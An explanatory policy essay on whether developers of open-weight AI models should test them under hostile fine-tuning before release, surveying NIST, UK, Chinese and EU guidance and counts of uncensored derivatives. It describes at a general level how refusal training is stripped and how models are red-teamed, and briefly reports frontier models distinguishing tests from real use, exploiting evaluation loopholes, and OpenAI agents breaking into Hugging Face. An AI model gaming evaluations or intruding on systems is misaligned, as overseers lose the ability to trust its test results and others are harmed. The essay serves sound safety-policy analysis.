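# Should developers test AI models against fine-tuning and safeguard removal before releasing them?

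## What happens to a model's safeguards after release, and what would the duty require?

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Meta, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all released such models. Developers usually train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the parameters can retrain a model until it no longer refuses. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in draft guidance, and several government safety institutes therefore want the original developer, the organisation that trained and first released the model, to find out before release what the model could do after hostile modification. Whether this duty is ordinary prudence or in effect a ban on open weights depends partly on how models work and partly on what the duty requires.

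### Weights, fine-tuning and refusals

A language model consists mainly of a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The model acquires most of its knowledge in this stage.

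Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a new, usually much smaller dataset, and it changes the same numbers that the original training did. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to write medical notes, or a university might adapt one to a minority language that the original developer neglected.

Refusal training is a kind of fine-tuning. The developer collects harmful requests, pairs them with replies that decline, and adjusts the weights until the model also declines new requests of a similar kind. This changes what the model will answer but has much less effect on what it is able to answer. Hadley (2026) draws the same distinction for counterterrorism in *Guardrails Under Test*, where a model's capability limits how much help it could give a terrorist and its guardrails determine how much of that help a user gets.

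### What stays on the developer's servers

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls. Users reach it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software query the model, and the weights stay with the developer. The developer can therefore build other protections around the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic banned and reported accounts that were using Claude, its hosted model, for work that could have supported biological weapons, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. A developer cannot monitor use in this way when a model runs on someone else's computer.

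| Safeguard | Where it operates | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Around the model, on the developer's servers | Work only if the person running the model keeps them on |
| Identity checks, usage monitoring, account bans | On the developer's servers | No equivalent for downloaded copies |
| Patches and withdrawal | On the developer's servers | The developer can publish a new version, but old copies still run |
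| Refusal training | In the weights | Travels with the model, and others can train it away |
| Pretraining data filtering (removing hazardous material so that the model never learns it) | In the weights | Travels with the model, and is harder to reverse |

Developers can publish a filter alongside the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, think this is valuable but add that anyone with access to the model can trivially disable the filter. Labels that mark text or images as machine-made have much the same weakness. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that a company can attach such labels when it serves a model through an API, but a person running the model locally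 can leave them out.

Hosting a model doesn't guarantee that its safeguards will hold either. Users get past the refusals of hosted models with cleverly worded prompts. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model through an API, which Tse and colleagues note can override its guardrails. But the host still has a chance to notice the abuse and respond.

### Why a release cannot be recalled

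In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues compare that episode with the case of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released later the same year. When they wrote, people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month. If a similar fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have replaced the copies they had already downloaded.

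Removing a model from Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, helps somewhat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review for governments, describes removal as a significant barrier to many casual misusers. It does little against a motivated person, because copies survive on private disks and other sites. Uploaders also repackage popular models in compressed formats that run on ordinary hardware. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of models whose makers had stripped out the refusals, found an average of 2.4 repackaged versions for each original. One account in the survey had posted 936 of these versions before the account disappeared from Hugging Face, and copies remained in circulation.

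A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterward. This is the main reason the argument about testing centers on the period before release, when a bad test result can still change what the developer does.

### How common modification is

People often modify open models, mostly for harmless reasons. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of how models on Hugging Face descend from one another, found that fine-tuned versions of earlier models accounted for 21% of downloads. Such a model is a derivative, and the person or company that makes it is a downstream modifier, whatever the purpose.

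Some derivatives are made only to remove the original model's refusals. In May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method of removing them, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report republished by WXXI News. CBS News, in an article from after July 2026, found more than 8,000 under the search phrase for that method.

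Broader searches give larger totals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 models without safeguards among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, and the number of newly created ones rose from 42 to 872 between April 2023 and March 2025. 10a Labs counted 12,360 repositories (a repository is a project page with its files) from January 2024 to early March 2026. Only 3,471 held original models with their safeguards removed, while 8,164 held compressed copies and the rest held mergers of several models or sets of malicious training data. An average of about 89 originals appeared each month before November 2025, and about 338 a month after it.

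These counts use different search terms and definitions, so they can't be combined into a single trend. 10a Labs used a language model to sort the repositories it counted, and no human checked the results. Search results also depend on what uploaders choose to call their files. Still, the counts would have to be off by a factor of about a hundred to change the conclusion. Removal is cheap and now takes little expertise. A developer that publishes weights today could not plausibly claim to be surprised when its model loses its refusals. This matters legally because the standard of reasonable care depends on what harm a prudent actor would foresee.

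The evidence is thinner for the largest models. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of entries were models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, a size that runs on a laptop or a home graphics card. Tse and colleagues argue that at the frontier the danger comes mainly from well-resourced actors, since serving and fine-tuning the biggest models takes substantial computing power and skill. Hadley is less reassured by size, because someone with the means could strip a large model's safeguards once and then sell access to it from a permissive country. He reports that large open models have lost their guardrails within days of release, though he concedes that removing them is an uncertain process at frontier scale and often degrades the model.

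In a pilot test, Hadley's organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, put harmful requests to 27 models, including two community versions without safety training. Those two complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Across the whole pilot, models refused outright 57% of the time. Two models is a very small sample, and compliance is a crude measure because a model can agree to help and then give useless advice.

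Some people have legitimate reasons to want a model without refusals. Security researchers use such models, and police forces may use them to simulate attacks. Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents after the guardrails of leading closed models blocked the work as a suspected attack. When 10a Labs looked at 1,643 software projects that used or recommended models without refusals, it classed a quarter as plainly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Developers can therefore foresee that some people will remove the safeguards and that a minority of them will mean harm.

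### Damage without bad intent

Safeguards can also weaken when nobody is trying to remove them. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that refusal training changed, and even training on a harmless task can undo some of the refusal training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), researchers fine-tuned safety-trained models on just 100 harmless examples and then tested them on a standard set of harmful requests. Before the fine-tuning, none of these requests succeeded. Afterwards more than 52% did, even when the researchers reduced the damage by picking the examples that conflicted least with the earlier training.

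The study measured whether a model would answer but did not assess how dangerous the answers were. Still, the hospital that fine-tunes a model on its medical notes could end up with one far more likely to answer harmful requests than the one it downloaded, and it would have no reason to check. Testing only the released version would not reveal this change, but a developer that also tests the model after ordinary fine-tuning can at least warn its users.

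### Testing, mitigating and withholding

People who argue about "the duty" frequently mean different obligations: to test the modified model, to mitigate and disclose the risks the test finds, or to withhold the weights if the risk stays too high. A law or standard could impose any of these without the others, and objections to one often don't apply to another.

Under a duty to test, a developer would need to find out how capable its model is once the refusals are removed, and how much more capable a determined person could make it with further training. In a worst-case fine-tuning test, the developer retrains its own model to be as dangerous as possible in a chosen domain, such as biology or hacking, and measures the result. Showing only that the refusals can be removed would be almost pointless, because many models with their refusals removed are already in circulation.

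Tse and colleagues want developers to measure what a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights. Few such actors exist, but one of them can remove a model's safeguards and repost it for people with no technical skills. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model requires analyzing its potential harms under malicious fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* goes further and makes evaluation a condition of publishing weights. But a developer that ran the test, got an alarming result and published the weights anyway would still have met that condition.

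Mitigation and disclosure are the steps a developer takes after seeing the test result. To mitigate the risk, it might remove hazardous material from the training data and train again, which is expensive late in a project, or use safeguards meant to survive later fine-tuning, though researchers still dispute how durable these are. It can also stage the release. Z.AI, citing the risk of misuse, first gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then opened wider access through an API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Disclosing the test results lets hosting platforms, downstream modifiers and governments prepare. Hadley would have every developer of frontier open weights try to remove its own guardrails and publish what happened.

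Only the duty to withhold stops a release, and only that duty requires a threshold beyond which the risk is too high. Tse and colleagues would release a model with open weights if the risk stays broadly acceptable even for maliciously fine-tuned versions, restrict or stage access if the risk is tolerable only with added measures, and stop the release if the model crosses a red line. They also want a wider margin of safety for open weights than for hosted models, meaning a larger buffer between the risk a developer measures before release and the risk that may appear later. However, they say that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. Withholding can also be partial, since a company that keeps its weights private can still sell access to the model through an API or share the weights with approved researchers.

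Any such line depends on what the model is compared with. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. If three free models can already write a convincing scam email, a fourth that writes one equally well adds almost no risk, while the first free model able to break into a bank's network would add a great deal. A developer could therefore find its retrained model dangerous in absolute terms and still have a case for release, though critics answer that small additions of risk add up across releases.

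A duty to test and a duty to withhold are separate in principle, but in practice the first can lead to the second. If a company measures a serious danger in its own model and publishes the weights anyway, it creates a record that a claimant's lawyer could use against it. A cautious legal department may therefore treat a bad test result as a reason to withhold the weights even where no rule requires it. A small developer that cannot afford testing might also withhold its weights. A flat ban on open weights, by contrast, would impose a duty to withhold without a duty to test, since no test result could change the outcome.

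## What do NIST and the safety institutes ask of the original developer?

The most detailed official guidance on this kind of testing comes from the US AI Safety Institute, a unit of NIST. The institute published *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) for public comment in July 2024 and released a revised draft, also for comment, in January 2025.

Neither draft binds anyone. NIST added the word "voluntary" to the opening sentence of the January draft, which lets developers meet its objectives in whatever way they consider appropriate and proportionate to the risk. Both drafts rest on Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Any influence the January draft has comes from developers who choose to follow it and from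 people who cite it as a description of careful practice.

Several changes between the two drafts affect open weights:

| Point | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning in capability tests | No mention, though developers should assess what someone with the weights could achieve | One of several ways to maximize the model's performance |
| Testing without safeguards | No explicit mention | An explicit suggestion |
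| Marginal risk | Part of the impact estimate for each misuse scenario | Part of the scope of the whole document |
| Unacceptable risk | The developer sets a threshold for each scenario | The developer matches mitigations to capabilities |
| Risk that the developer cannot manage | Modify, delay or cancel the deployment | Modify or delay the deployment |
| Hosting platforms and downstream modifiers | Outside the focus | A separate section on their roles |

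The January draft is more explicit about testing a modified model, and it asks for less once the result is in.

### Which models the guidance covers

Both drafts take their definition of a dual-use foundation model from the executive order. Such a model has broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. It also performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, or "could be easily modified" to do so. Those tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons and automating powerful cyberattacks.

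The definition's wording on modification means it covers models that are harmless as released. It also covers models released with safeguards meant to keep users from the dangerous capability, so adding refusal training doesn't exempt a model from the guidance. To be sure whether the guidance applies, a developer needs some idea of what its model could do after modification, so the definition already assumes a rough version of the test.

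NIST doesn't specify what counts as "easily." A hobbyist with a rented graphics card and a specialist team with private data and months to work could both modify the same model, with very different results. Whether the model falls under the definition may depend on which of them the developer considers.

The size floor leaves out many of the models that people modify, since the laptop-sized models common in the 10a Labs survey fall well below "tens of billions" of parameters. NIST acknowledges that people can misuse smaller specialized models, but it excludes them from the document. That is reasonable while small models remain weak, and less so if they keep improving.

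In January NIST also limited the document to marginal risk. In the July draft, it had told developers to compare a model with the other tools an attacker could use, but only as one step in estimating the impact of a misuse scenario. The change helps developers of open models that trail the frontier, since a model that offers nothing beyond what people can already download adds little risk for its developer to manage.

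### Measuring what an attacker could do

NIST describes a process that starts before training, when the developer forecasts the new model's abilities from "proxy models," meaning models already in use that have similar capabilities. The developer then uses that forecast to list threat profiles, each setting out who might misuse the model, which tasks they would need to complete, how the model could help and what harm would follow.

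Practice 4.1, the most relevant part of the guidance here, covers how to measure a model's dangerous abilities. NIST lets developers begin with quick automated tests. If those show that the model lacks a dangerous ability, the developer can stop there. If the results are unclear or worrying, the developer moves on to slower, more precise tests. NIST also asks developers to keep the test questions out of the training data, so that a high score doesn't just reflect memorization.

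The two drafts differ on how hard developers should try to draw out a model's capabilities. In July NIST wanted developers to assess what an attacker could achieve with access to the weights and the ability to combine the model with other tools. Every open release makes exactly this kind of attacker possible, but the draft didn't name a method for the assessment. In January NIST dropped the reference to weights and named the methods. It said developers should maximize the model's performance on the test through adjusted prompts, better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks), fine-tuning "or other means."

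Because of that "or", a developer that improved its prompts without changing the weights could claim to have followed the January text, although it would have learned little about what an attacker could do by fine-tuning. Neither draft specifies what data to fine-tune on, how much computing power to use or whether to remove the refusals first. The developer has to decide those details itself, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss.

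Under both drafts, the developer should allow for the difference between its own effort and an attacker's. A company might give five engineers three weeks, while outsiders will have years, and tools that didn't exist at the time of the test. In its appendix on cyber misuse, NIST acknowledges that evaluators can't recreate the decentralized experimenting that follows a release. It suggests that they forecast the likely gains from that experimenting and assume larger ones for a model unlike its predecessors. It also acknowledges that better methods for estimating these gains don't yet exist.

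The same appendix uses a small calculation to show how a test result could become an estimate of risk. Suppose a model fully automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time. Each attack then needs only 80% of the time it used to, so the same attackers can launch 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If harm grows in proportion, total harm is 1.25 times the baseline and the marginal risk is 0.25 times the baseline.

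The calculation also shows why it matters which version of the model the developer tests. If the released version automates 20% of the work but a fine-tuned version automates half of it, the number of attacks doubles (1/0.5 = 2) and the marginal risk equals the baseline risk. A developer that tested only the released version would underestimate the marginal risk by a factor of four. NIST warns that real attacks won't follow the formula exactly. Each additional target may be harder to break into than the last, which would lower the figure, but cheaper attacks could attract more attackers, which would raise it.

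### Fine-tuning in biology and hacking

In January NIST added two long appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyber misuse. They are uneven on fine-tuning.

NIST's cyber appendix treats fine-tuning as a normal part of elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full capability. NIST advises evaluators to experiment on a development set of practice tasks and measure the result on separate test tasks, because otherwise they may tune the system to the tasks used to score it. It adds that research has shown large gains from elicitation in cybersecurity.

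The biological appendix has much less on the subject. NIST mentions fine-tuning on private datasets as a factor in judging how capable a threat actor is. It also notes that someone who steals the weights can get around pretraining data filtering by fine-tuning the model on the data the developer left out. Anyone who downloads public weights can do the same, but NIST doesn't discuss that case there. Its list of additions that might raise a model's performance includes access to reference material, longer reasoning and outside tools, but not fine-tuning. The remedies it describes in most detail, such as checking users' identities and varying their level of access, only work when somebody hosts the model. A separate appendix on designing measurement tasks doesn't mention fine-tuning.

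Practice 4.1 still applies to biology, but a developer of open weights would find less guidance on modification in this field, where a mistake could kill the most people.

The biological appendix does offer a less demanding option for smaller developers. NIST regards detailed threat profiles as necessary mainly when a model may extend what malicious actors can already do. Otherwise, a developer can compare its model with one that has better-understood risks. If laboratory studies have shown that model A gives real help with making viruses, and model B scores much lower than A on laboratory troubleshooting questions, the developer of B might conclude that its risk is manageable. If B's weights will be open, though, the developer ought to fine-tune B before making the comparison, since a low score on the released version is weak evidence of how B would score after an attacker modified it.

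### Testing with the safeguards off

Practice 4.2 covers red-teaming, in which a team tries to misuse the model as an attacker would. NIST asks developers to consider each level of access an attacker might have, from a limited API to the model's code and parameters, and to find the lowest level at which the team succeeds.

This helps the developer choose how to release the model. If the team can misuse the model through an API, the developer has a problem even if it keeps the weights private. If the team succeeds only when it has the weights, the developer could host the model with some confidence but should hesitate to publish the weights. If the team fails even with the weights, the case for open release is stronger, though a determined attacker might still succeed.

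In January NIST added a suggestion to test the model without its safeguards, with them, and as part of a finished product. For open-weight models, the test without safeguards is the most realistic of the three, because anyone who wants to can remove the refusals. Tse and colleagues, whose framework covers only open-weight models, ask developers to estimate before training how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards than with them. They cite research in which that difference grew as models got larger, so a developer planning a bigger model can't assume that the same safety training will cover the same share of the risk.

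NIST softened the practice in other ways. In July, it told developers to verify, before judging misuse unlikely, that a well-resourced red team was unable to misuse the model, and to rely on outside experts who were meaningfully independent of the company. In January, it asked them to evaluate whether such a team could misuse the model, and it made independence one of several considerations in choosing the team. The January wording makes it easier to run a modest exercise and report the result, whereas under the July wording a developer that hadn't tried hard to break its model had no basis for calling it safe.

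In January, however, NIST began asking developers to consider how quickly they could fix a flaw once the public learns of it. This counts against open weights because copies that people have already downloaded keep the flaw.

### What the developer does with the result

In July, NIST wanted developers to pursue only deployments whose misuse risk they had adequately managed, and it counted publishing weights as a deployment. A developer that couldn't manage the risk would have to decide whether to modify, delay or cancel the deployment. In January, NIST kept the options to modify or delay but dropped the option to cancel. It also replaced "not develop the model at all" with delaying development in its list of mitigations.

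An indefinite delay has the same effect as cancelling, so the practical difference may be small. The January draft also tells developers to consider a more limited deployment, which for an open model could mean offering it only through an API. But the July draft had asked developers to set in advance, for each threat profile, a level of risk they would not accept. The January draft replaced that with a plan that matches mitigations to expected capabilities, within whatever risk the company will tolerate. NIST largely kept the duties to test and mitigate, but left the duty to withhold mostly to the developer's judgment.

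NIST also sets out the margin of safety in Practice 5.3. Suppose a developer is willing to release a model that completes up to 30% of a set of hacking tasks, and the version it fine-tuned itself completes 24%. If the developer expects outsiders to add another 10 percentage points after release, the likely figure is 34%, which is over the limit.

The July draft defined the margin as the distance between the estimated risk and the developer's tolerance, which is 6 points in the example. The January draft defined it as the distance between the estimated risk and the risk that appears in actual use, which is 10. A developer needs both figures to compare the room it has with the room it needs. NIST recommends a larger margin where a risk is more severe or less certain, but it gives no method for choosing the size, so a company that wants to publish can always pick a small one.

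Appendix B of both drafts includes a warning that once weights are widely available, the options for rolling a model back or preventing further sharing and modification are severely limited. In July NIST put this warning in a table row about whether the level of access to the weights was appropriate, so it applied to the decision whether to publish them. In January NIST moved it to a row about staged release, where it applies to when to publish, and added advice to consider offering a model through an API first to understand its effects.

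Months of API use during a staged release may reveal little about what people will do once they can fine-tune the model, because customers who use the hosted version leave its refusals in place. The stronger reason for staging is that it gives defenders a head start. In the cyber appendix, NIST describes a developer that gives a model with strong bug-finding skills to verified organizations first, so that they can fix their software before attackers get the same tool. Z.AI later did something similar with GLM-5.3. NIST cautions that many organizations install patches slowly and that some old systems can no longer receive them.

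After publication, the developer's remaining tasks are modest. NIST suggests that it keep a channel for reporting misuse and work with hosting platforms on versions whose makers intend to increase misuse. Under the January draft, downstream modifiers should use the original developer's information as a starting point and manage the risks that their own changes introduce. A company that adapts a model for customer service can do that, but someone who fine-tunes a model to write ransomware will not, so the original developer's tests before release still have to cover hostile modification.

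### The British guidance and the international review

The UK AI Security Institute published *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* in August 2025. Tse and colleagues draw on it mainly for its mitigations. Developers can filter hazardous material out of the training data, publish a guard model (a separate filter that checks prompts and replies) alongside the weights, document their evaluations, and widen access in stages. Hosting platforms can check who downloads a model and monitor how people use it, since the developer no longer can.

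The British institute acknowledges that a guard model is easy to switch off. It may still prevent accidental harm and deter unskilled attackers, and it gives companies that build on the model a starting point. The institute also acknowledges that filtering is limited because researchers haven't established which training material produces which capabilities, so a developer that wants to remove the ability to design a toxin doesn't know exactly which documents to delete.

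The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes evaluation a condition of publishing weights and accepts that the benefits of open release may outweigh the added risk. It also warns that small risks can add up across releases, which a developer would miss if it tested its model only against last month's best open model. The report says frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a reassuring result before release is weaker evidence than it used to be. Giving auditors full access before release, and then releasing to progressively larger groups, could help catch what the developer missed.

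### Why open models might need lower thresholds

In the framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI, Tse and colleagues regard capability tests under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before open release, whereas NIST offers fine-tuning as one option. They also want developers to consider other ways of altering a model, including editing particular weights, merging it with another model, compressing it and planting hidden triggers. Auditors should have full access to the weights, because nobody can test these alterations through an API. If the developer later changes the training data, the model's tools or the form of release, it should retest the affected parts.

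The framework is narrower than NIST's guidance, covering only open-weight models that approach or match the frontier in a dangerous field. It calls for the most intensive testing and an outside audit if a model exceeds the best closed models, standard tests if it matches them, and only simplified evaluation if it is well below them.

Its most distinctive claim is that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. Tse and colleagues build the argument on four dimensions of risk:

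- Deployment environment is the setting in which people use the model. The host of a closed model can enforce rules and watch for abuse, whereas people can run an open model anywhere, so the same capability is more likely to lead to misuse that nobody stops.
- Threat source covers who or what might cause the harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. Publishing weights exposes the model to all of them at once, and the strongest can pass a stripped version to the weakest.
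- Enabling capability is what the model can do without its safeguards. For open weights, the developer should judge this by what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning.
- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm, for instance because companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' requests.

The model crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues want an overall judgment rather than a separate threshold for each dimension, and they propose no figures.

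The argument is broadly sound, but a developer could easily apply it twice. Suppose a hosted model counts as dangerous once it completes 30% of a set of tasks, and fine-tuning usually adds 10 points. An open model that scores 20% as released could then reach 30% after fine-tuning, so a lower line for the released version makes sense. But if the developer has already fine-tuned its model and measured the result, the score includes those 10 points, and the developer shouldn't also lower the line to account for them. A lower line could still make sense because the developer of an open model can't monitor users, ban them, or choose who gets access. Tse and colleagues refer to a lower line for capability "as-released," which is consistent with applying it to the model before fine-tuning, but a company in a hurry might use the lower line as a substitute for the fine-tuning test.

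Resilience raises a harder problem, because the same model can be acceptable in a well-prepared society and unacceptable in a poorly prepared one. Public weights cross borders, so a developer can't release them only to countries with good biosecurity. Either the threshold has to suit the least prepared society, which would rule out a lot of releases, or some societies carry risks that others judged acceptable. Tse and colleagues don't resolve this, but they argue that openness can build resilience, because defenders can run and adapt the models too, and that community work on finding threats may allow thresholds to rise over time.

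### Green, yellow and red zones

Tse and colleagues use the resulting judgment to sort models into three zones: green for open release, yellow for restricted or staged access, and red for no release. Green-zone models still need ordinary documentation and some follow-up monitoring. If a model crosses a red line in a field such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, the developer suspends the release until it has evaluated the model again.

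Open and hosted models differ most in the yellow zone, where risk is tolerable only with added measures. For a hosted model, the developer would check users' identities, restrict inputs and outputs, and oversee how customers deploy the model. These measures all depend on the developer controlling access, so an open model in this zone needs staged release, access for vetted researchers only, or hosting through an API while the developer decides whether to release the weights.

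Staged release doesn't remove the difficulty, because the final stage makes the weights public. A model that was tolerable only with restrictions won't be safer by then unless something else has changed, such as defenders fixing the flaws it could exploit. A developer that follows the framework should give a reason other than the passage of time for moving a model into the green zone.

Tse and colleagues also want developers to report how uncertain their estimates are. Once the weights are released, the remaining risk depends largely on whether the model's safety training survives further training, and standard tests of such defenses can make them look more durable than they are. A developer that puts a model in the green zone and later finds that it belongs in the red one can't withdraw the weights, so hosting platforms and other defenders have to limit the damage.

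Z.AI publishes open models and has a commercial interest in rules that let it continue. That may explain why the framework offers so many alternatives to withholding a model. This interest also makes the framework's support for worst-case testing more notable, since Z.AI would bear the cost.

### What China asks of open-source developers

China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards body, published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on September 14, 2026. Tse and colleagues summarize what TC260 says about open models, though they cite version 3.0 in one place and refer to version 2.0 in another. In their account, TC260 wants model providers and open-source communities to develop shared rules, tell users about the risks and security responsibilities that come with a downloaded model, and specify prohibited uses.

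These duties are to disclose and to set terms. The summary includes no duty to fine-tune a model adversarially before releasing it. Written prohibitions do little against someone who modifies a model maliciously, and Tse and colleagues note that use restrictions don't reliably carry over when people upload altered versions. Disclosure is more useful to a hospital or a small company, which might not otherwise know that its own fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals.

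TC260 would divide responsibility between the original developer and the people who download its models, as NIST began to do in January 2025. Nobody has settled how much each should bear. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* on this point and leave open who is accountable when someone modifies a released model and causes harm with it.

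## Does any law impose this duty?

No law in force explicitly requires developers to test their models by fine-tuning them for harm before publishing the weights. The European Union comes closest. Its AI Act requires the companies behind the most advanced models to test them and reduce the risks, and companies that sign the accompanying voluntary code agree to use safeguards that can withstand fine-tuning attacks. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which dealt more explicitly with modified models, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53, which California adopted a year later, relies mostly on disclosure.

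| Text | Status | Testing | Mitigation | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binds developers of the most advanced models | Adversarial testing, method left open | Yes | The Commission can seek restriction or withdrawal |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | Must match what misusers could draw out of the model | Must hold up under attacks such as fine-tuning | Yes, if the risk is unacceptable |
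| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Had to cover modification after training | Reasonable care, including for derivatives | Yes, at unreasonable risk |
| California SB 53 | In force | Developer discloses its own approach | Developer discloses its own approach | No |

### The open-source exemption in the AI Act

The AI Act puts its duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the company that develops a model able to do many kinds of task and places it on the EU market under its own name. A company based outside Europe can be a provider, and offering a download counts as placing a model on the market. For a new open-weight model, the provider is normally the original developer. Uploading the model to a public library doesn't make the library the provider, according to *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's summary of how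 the European Commission interprets the Act.

Open-source developers have an exemption, but it has little to do with safety. The European Commission's *Article 53* frees them from drawing up technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, they must publish the weights, the architecture and usage information, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. They also needn't appoint a representative in the EU, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption makes no difference to adversarial testing, because developers of closed models of the same size aren't required to do it either.

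The exemption ends once a model counts as posing "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The developer of a model in this class must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply whether or not the developer publishes the weights.

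The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety part had assumed that 5 to 15 providers would fall into this class, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The three models they gave as examples, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are all hosted. They also warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years, and they urged the Commission to update it. If the Commission doesn't, an open-weight developer far behind the frontier could face the full set of duties, or at least have to argue that they don't apply to it.

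The Commission associates 10²³ operations with a model of about one billion parameters, and the systemic-risk threshold is a hundred times higher. Most of the laptop-sized models whose refusals people remove would fall well below that threshold.

### Fine-tuning in the Code of Practice

The duty to conduct adversarial testing leaves open whether this includes retraining the model. Most of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing is voluntary and doesn't prove compliance, but a developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Meta, then the best-known American developer of open weights, declined to sign in July 2025.

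Signatories agree to elicit their model's capabilities with state-of-the-art techniques, and fine-tuning is one of the examples given. They commit more firmly to at least matching the elicitation abilities of the "misuse actors" relevant to each risk scenario. If a company hosts its model and doesn't let customers fine-tune it, the people who might misuse it are limited to prompts and tools, so a test with very good prompts and tools could be enough. If the company publishes the weights, the same people can also retrain the model, and a test without fine-tuning no longer matches what they can do. The commitment therefore requires more of open-weight developers, although it doesn't single them out.

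A developer still has a lot of discretion, because it writes the scenarios and so decides which misusers are relevant. The Code's section on protecting weights from theft describes an outside attacker as about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, but nothing in the Code applies that description to elicitation. The Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, which is short compared with the attacker's several months.

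Two other provisions make it hard for a developer to test only the version with safeguards. The Code's definition of "model" generally includes versions with few or no safeguards, so the developer must account for their risks too. The developer must also report to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, how the risk with safeguards in place compares with the risk when the model is fully elicited.

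Signatories of the Code agree that their safeguards will be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how they release the model. Read strictly, this would stop almost every open release, because refusal training on its own is so easy to defeat. But the Code also ties how thoroughly a safeguard must be tested to how much the developer's risk assessment depends on it, which suggests a more workable reading.

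The Code can be read as containing a duty to withhold weights, but only for models whose safety depends on safeguards that an attacker can remove. If a model's risk is acceptable only because the model refuses harmful requests, the developer can't publish the weights and comply with the Code unless those refusals survive fine-tuning. It could still host the model. Some models offer little help with a pathogen even after someone strips their refusals and trains them on virology papers. Their developers can call the risk acceptable without relying on refusals, so it matters little that anyone can remove them.

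The Code also states this rule in general terms. Signatories will release a model only if they find the risk acceptable after adding a safety margin for weak elicitation, later gains in capability and disabled safeguards. Otherwise, they may have to restrict, withhold or withdraw the model. The suggested safeguards include staged access, such as "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". The Code's list of possible sources of risk includes the release strategy and how easily an attacker can remove a model's guardrails.

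Each company sets its own risk tiers, as under NIST's guidance, but the tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The company must also justify its tiers to a regulator, which NIST doesn't require, so a company that sets them very high would have to defend them in writing.

A signatory may also skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that has already passed, which it can show partly with lightweight benchmark scores. A developer could misuse this exemption by comparing a new open model with its own hosted one, since the two could have identical scores. That comparison would not qualify, because the exemption also requires that the company foresee no materially different risk scenario, and publishing the weights creates one.

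The Code's security commitments protect a model's weights from theft, but they don't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights are already public. If one developer publishes a very strong model, every signatory with a weaker one can stop following those commitments for it. The exemption is logical, since a thief would gain little, but it means that a mistaken decision to publish can loosen protections at other companies.

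### Who answers for a modified model in Europe

Someone who modifies a model can also become a provider. The Commission's guidelines, as quoted by PYMNTS, say this happens only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In practice, the Commission treats the modifier as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

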